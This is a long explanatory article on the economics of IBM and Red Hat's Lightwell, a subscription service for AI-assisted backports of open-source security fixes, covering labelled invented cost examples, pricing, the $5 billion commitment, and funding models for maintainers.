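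The following figures are invented. A flaw affects 100 firms that all use the same old version of a library. Each could write its own backport in 40 hours and install it in 5, or one supplier could spend 60 hours on a more thorough backport for everyone. An hour of work costs $100.

| | Every firm writes its own | One supplier writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the backport | 100 × 40 hours = $400,000 | 60 hours = $6,000 |
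| Installing it | 100 × 5 hours = $50,000 | 100 × 5 hours = $50,000 |
| Total | $450,000 | $56,000 |

Sharing the work saves $394,000, and the subscription price determines how the supplier and the firms split that saving. If the supplier charges each firm $60, it only covers its costs and the firms keep the whole saving. If it charges $3,000, it makes a profit of $294,000 and each firm saves $1,000. A firm should accept any price below the $4,000 it would spend writing the backport itself.

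The library's maintainer also spends three unpaid hours reviewing the supplier's fix for the newest version. Neither total includes that time. At the same hourly rate, the review would cost $300, or $3 per firm.

The saving depends on firms needing the same backport. If the 100 firms used 50 different old versions, and each version took the full 60 hours, the supplier's writing costs would rise to $300,000 and the total saving would fall to $100,000. If every firm used a different version, using the supplier would cost more than having each firm do the work itself. In practice, the second backport of a fix is usually easier than the first, but the saving still depends heavily on how many customers share a version.

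Ashley calls these shared economics "the fragile part" of Lightwell for much the same reason. The service needs enough members with enough libraries in common. Ashley suggests many companies may be willing to join, citing a Futurum survey of 393 decision-makers in which 78% of chief information officers named governance, compliance and data security as major barriers to delivering software. That's weak evidence of demand, because a company can consider security a barrier without wanting to spend a million dollars on Lightwell.

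AI changes the calculation by reducing the hours each backport takes. Krishna said IBM had considered this business before, but five years ago it would have needed "an army of people" with expertise in each package, and the return wasn't clear. He said IBM had now built a kind of factory that uses AI models to patch even software its own staff don't know well. If the models cut the work per version from 60 hours to 6, the supplier could serve 100 firms on 100 different versions for $110,000, including installation. But this works only if the patches are good, and checking them in an unfamiliar library is the hardest step to speed up.

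### How Red Hat chose its prices

Red Hat set its prices by looking at what customers would otherwise spend. Hicks told CRN that the company wanted customers to see that they clearly couldn't solve the problem themselves for the same money, even if they were the best in the world at AI. He added that Red Hat didn't want price to be a barrier.

At the example's $4,000 per backport, a Network subscription of about $1 million pays for itself if it replaces 250 backports a year. A large bank with hundreds of variants of the same library could reach that number, especially if its alternative is to pay for upgrades. A company that needs 20 backports a year would pay $50,000 for each.

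Some customers told Hicks that they didn't want to pay for this. He said he understood, but didn't think people should have been downloading software from the internet and trusting it. Their complaint shows the free-rider problem from the customer's side. They had used the libraries for years without paying and had come to see that as normal.

### What the $5 billion covers

IBM and Red Hat have never clearly explained the $5 billion they attached to Lightwell. Red Hat called it a "commitment" in its May announcement but didn't give a time period or say how much would go to salaries, computing or anything else. The July launch announcement describes Lightwell as building on the same commitment.

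IBM repeated the figure in a letter to shareholders six days after the launch (Krishna, 2026, *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors*). The letter's next paragraph says IBM plans to invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years, covering research, capital spending, manufacturing, acquisitions and building up the wider industry. IBM didn't publish a term or spending categories for Lightwell, though it does for some of its other large commitments.

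IBM's cash forecasts suggest that most of the $5 billion isn't new spending in 2026. At the start of the year, IBM expected its free cash flow, the cash left after running and investing in the business, to grow by about $1 billion. In July, with Lightwell on sale, it kept that forecast even though it had lowered its revenue forecast. Free cash flow for the first half of the year was $4.8 billion, so it would have been hard to spend an extra $5 billion and still meet the forecast. IBM was also cutting costs elsewhere, which could have offset part of the spending. But the forecasts fit better if IBM is spreading the $5 billion over several years or including the cost of existing staff.

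It is equally unclear whether the 20,000 engineers are new, reassigned or part-time. In May the companies said they would "deploy" them and contrasted this with other technology companies that were cutting technical staff. In July, IBM said the engineers would "oversee and scale" the AI repair work. Hicks told CRN that building Lightwell took support from "everything Red Hat has and everything IBM has", which sounds more like drawing on existing staff than hiring. The engineers' listed jobs also include working on upstream projects, which Red Hat's staff did long before Lightwell.

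Dividing $5 billion by 20,000 gives $250,000 per engineer, but that figure can't serve as a budget without a period. It might cover a well-paid American engineer's salary and benefits for one year, but spread over five years it would be $50,000 a year, which wouldn't be enough. The $5 billion may also have to pay for AI models and computers, and some of the engineers' salaries may come from other budgets.

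How long the $5 billion would last depends heavily on how much time the 20,000 engineers spend on Lightwell. If they worked on it full-time at an assumed $150,000 a year each, they would cost $3 billion a year and the money would run out in 20 months. If they worked on it one day a week, the money would last more than eight years. A count of full-time staff would be much more useful to customers and maintainers than either published number.

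### What IBM told investors

On the July call, an analyst asked Krishna how big the opportunity was. He said it was early days and that the market for protecting open-source software could turn out to be $5 billion, $10 billion or $15 billion. This is an estimate of the total addressable market, meaning everything that all possible customers might spend with all suppliers, rather than a forecast of IBM's sales. The range is too wide to rely on heavily.

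Krishna said IBM would measure itself by how many hundreds of clients it could sign up "over the first many months". At $1 million a year each, 300 Network customers would bring in $300 million, less than half a percent of IBM's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate of $17.2 billion a quarter. Reaching $5 billion a year would take 5,000 Network customers or 1,000 in the Clearinghouse.

IBM didn't give a revenue figure for Lightwell on the call, two weeks after sales began. Red Hat's revenue had grown 11% in the second quarter, but the quarter ended before the launch, so Lightwell can't explain much of the growth. *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) reports that growth in Red Hat's bookings was back in the high teens by October. A total for all of Red Hat doesn't show how many of those contracts were for Lightwell, and Krishna discussed it alongside OpenShift, Red Hat's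 platform for running applications.

Krishna also had good reason to promote Lightwell in July. His letter mainly explained a disappointing quarter in which IBM's revenue grew only 1%. He partly blamed clients "distracted" by cybersecurity concerns, then presented a product that addresses those concerns.

Lightwell may be worth more to IBM than its subscription revenue, because it could lead to other sales. Hicks called it a "conversation lead and opener" for the company's partners, who can start by discussing a customer's libraries and move on to the Linux and OpenShift systems underneath. His recommendation of IBM Concert could also bring in sales.

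### Where the subscription money goes

Subscribers pay Red Hat and IBM for the patches, and many will also pay a consultant to help install them. IBM announced Deloitte as a partner in June (IBM, 2026) and added LTM, another services company, in September (IBM, 2026). IBM's own consulting division also offers this help, so IBM may earn money from both the patches and installing them.

Some of the money probably goes to AI companies. In June, Krishna said that IBM isn't a provider of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell (*IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, 2026). The May announcement refers to lessons from Anthropic's Project Glasswing and an OpenAI cybersecurity program, but doesn't name the models that write Lightwell's patches or give their cost.

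That cost could rise. Krishna said in the same interview that the hourly price of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, had doubled in six months, and he expected AI companies to charge far more for using their models. Lightwell's customers pay by the year, so Red Hat would have to absorb an increase until they renewed. It could use smaller models, which Krishna said cost about a hundredth as much to run, for easy backports. IBM sells tools for managing AI spending, so it benefits when customers believe prices will go up, but rising chip prices would still affect Lightwell.

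The projects whose code Lightwell repairs receive patches and some engineering time. Whether they also receive money is harder to establish.

### Payments to maintainers

Public evidence that Lightwell has paid a maintainer is hard to find. In the May announcement, the companies promise that engineers will work "alongside open source community leaders" and that they will share fixes upstream, but they don't mention payment. Hicks told CRN, without mentioning a sum, that Red Hat was working with the Linux Foundation and Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, to improve upstream software in general.

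Red Hat might still pay some maintainers, for instance by hiring them as contractors without announcing it. Duffy has said that the company sponsors foundations and employs people to work on projects full-time, but that support began before Lightwell and follows Red Hat's own priorities. No published terms give a maintainer whose library Lightwell repairs a right to share in the subscription revenue or a way to ask for a share.

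Paying for reviews would be cheap compared with what Red Hat charges. At the worked example's rates, three hours of review for each of the 400 previously unknown Java flaws would cost $120,000, about an eighth of one Network subscription. Even at 30 hours each, the total would be $1.2 million. The main constraint is probably maintainers' time. Payment won't give a volunteer with a full-time job and four free hours a week any more time for reviews unless it is large and regular enough to let them cut back on other work.

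If Red Hat paid only for accepting its patches, maintainers would have a reason to approve bad ones. Paying the same amount for rejecting one would avoid this. Some maintainers would refuse the money because they don't want an obligation to a company or because their employer forbids outside work, and they should still receive the patches.

### Grants and pledges

Other organizations already pay for open-source security without selling the results. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced a round of grants in March, ten weeks before Lightwell. Companies that join the Open Source Pledge, which the software company Sentry started, promise to pay maintainers directly. Vlad Miricioiu, who has worked on the pledge for about two years, described it in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026).

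| | Amount | Who pays | Who receives it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation grants | $12.5 million | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which manage the money | It must go toward open-source security |
| Alpha-Omega's grants up to March 2026 | More than $20 million in over 70 grants | Its backers, which include most of the same companies and Citi | Projects, registries and programming-language communities | It must go toward security work, such as audits |
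| Open Source Pledge | $7.2 million so far | Companies that join | Maintainers and foundations that each company chooses | Companies pay $2,000 a year for each developer they employ |

IBM and Red Hat aren't among the companies that funded the $12.5 million grant. The grant equals 0.25% of the $5 billion commitment, but the comparison is rough because the grant has named funders, while the commitment may consist largely of salaries.

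The main objection to the grants appears in the Linux Foundation's own announcement, where Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said that grant money alone won't solve the problem AI tools are causing for open-source security teams. He said the Open Source Security Foundation also has people and resources to help maintainers process the reports. That makes sense for a team with more reports than it can read, because it needs people to help read them.

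Alpha-Omega's co-founder, Michael Winser, hopes to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split among 100,000 projects, $12.5 million in grants would be $125 each, so the money can only make a difference if it pays for shared tools or goes to a few important projects. Alpha-Omega's past grants have averaged somewhat under $300,000, which suggests the second approach.

Concentrating the money is reasonable because so much code comes from so few people. Voss cites a Linux Foundation study of the fifty most-used packages, which found that 136 people had written over four-fifths of the code. Paying each of them $200,000 a year would cost about $27 million annually. But many of them may already have employers who pay for this work, and the fifty most-used packages are probably not the ones that most need help. The less famous libraries that Lightwell repairs could easily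 miss out on grants.

A different weakness of the pledge is that companies may not know whom to pay. Miricioiu said companies asked him because they didn't know whose code they depended on. He started scanning their dependencies to find out and discovered large gaps. For example, an application might contain a compiled copy of a library without listing it anywhere. Miricioiu and others have since set up the Software Stewardship Lab to work on problems like this. One of its directors, Andrew Nesbitt, runs a public index of 14.4 million packages and the connections between them.

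Red Hat has less of this problem because it has to know exactly which libraries it repairs. It could use its own catalog to list the maintainers to pay.

The pledge is also voluntary, so free riders can ignore it. At $2,000 per developer per year, the $7.2 million equals a year of payments for 3,600 developers, fewer than some large banks employ. A bank with 10,000 developers would pay $20 million a year under the pledge, about twenty times the price of Lightwell Network. The bank might prefer Lightwell even if the pledge did more good, because Lightwell gives it repaired packages that its competitors don't get for free.

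### Help in kind and public money

Some companies give services instead of cash. OpenSSF's *Empowering Open Source Security with Scalable Infrastructure* (2026) describes how Amazon Web Services gives projects credits for its cloud computers. Gradle, a build tool for Java, uses the credits to run hundreds of builds and tens of thousands of tests for every change to its code without maintaining its own servers. The writer, Mila Zhou, leads funding programs at Amazon, so the post leaves out the drawbacks. A project that builds its systems around one company's cloud may struggle to pay for them if the credits stop. Credits also can't pay a person to review a patch, though they leave a project with more cash for other things.

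Anthropic's support through Project Glasswing is also partly in kind, since maintainers get the findings for free. But each finding adds work for maintainers who already have a backlog. Anthropic's share of the Linux Foundation grants partly addresses this, because the money is meant to help maintainers deal with such reports.

Governments can prevent companies from free riding by funding shared code through taxes, which companies can't decline to pay. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency spends federal money on widely used open-source software. It can support a dull but important library even if no company would buy a subscription to do so. Germany may benefit overall if the repairs protect its own hospitals and businesses, though the usual objection is that other countries free ride on its taxpayers. Other governments could contribute too. Public programs depend on annual budgets, so maintainers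 can't assume that the money will continue.

### Charging companies at the registry

Voss thinks voluntary schemes have failed for thirty years because asking for money doesn't scale. *Nobody pays for open source* proposes collecting the money at the registry, where companies already pay businesses such as JFrog, Docker and Sonatype for services. Registries would charge companies for a supply of packages and automatically pass part of the money to the people who write them.

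This could succeed where license changes failed, because running a registry costs money every month. Anyone can copy Redis's code for free, but a free rival to a large registry would need servers, bandwidth and staff. Miricioiu said that the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, doesn't get enough money to cover its rising infrastructure costs. A registry that short of money has a good reason to charge its heaviest users, even before it passes anything on to maintainers.

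Dividing the money fairly would be difficult. Paying by download would reward packages that automated builds fetch repeatedly, and an author could earn more by splitting one library into ten. A library that rarely changes might earn little, since companies that keep local copies hardly ever download it. Registries could charge each company a flat fee and divide it according to which packages the company's applications contain, but they would need the dependency lists that Miricioiu found so incomplete.

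Lightwell already charges companies to use Red Hat's registry, which is the first half of Voss's proposal. Red Hat could add the second half, sharing that revenue with maintainers, without asking any other registry to change. If 300 customers each paid $1 million for a Network subscription and Red Hat passed on 1%, maintainers would receive $3 million a year, about a quarter of the Linux Foundation's March grants.

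Few customers would leave Red Hat if a rival such as TuxCare took a free ride by skipping the payment and charging less. At 1%, the rival's price advantage would be about $10,000 per customer, while switching suppliers cost $600,000 in testing alone in the earlier example of a bank with 300 applications.
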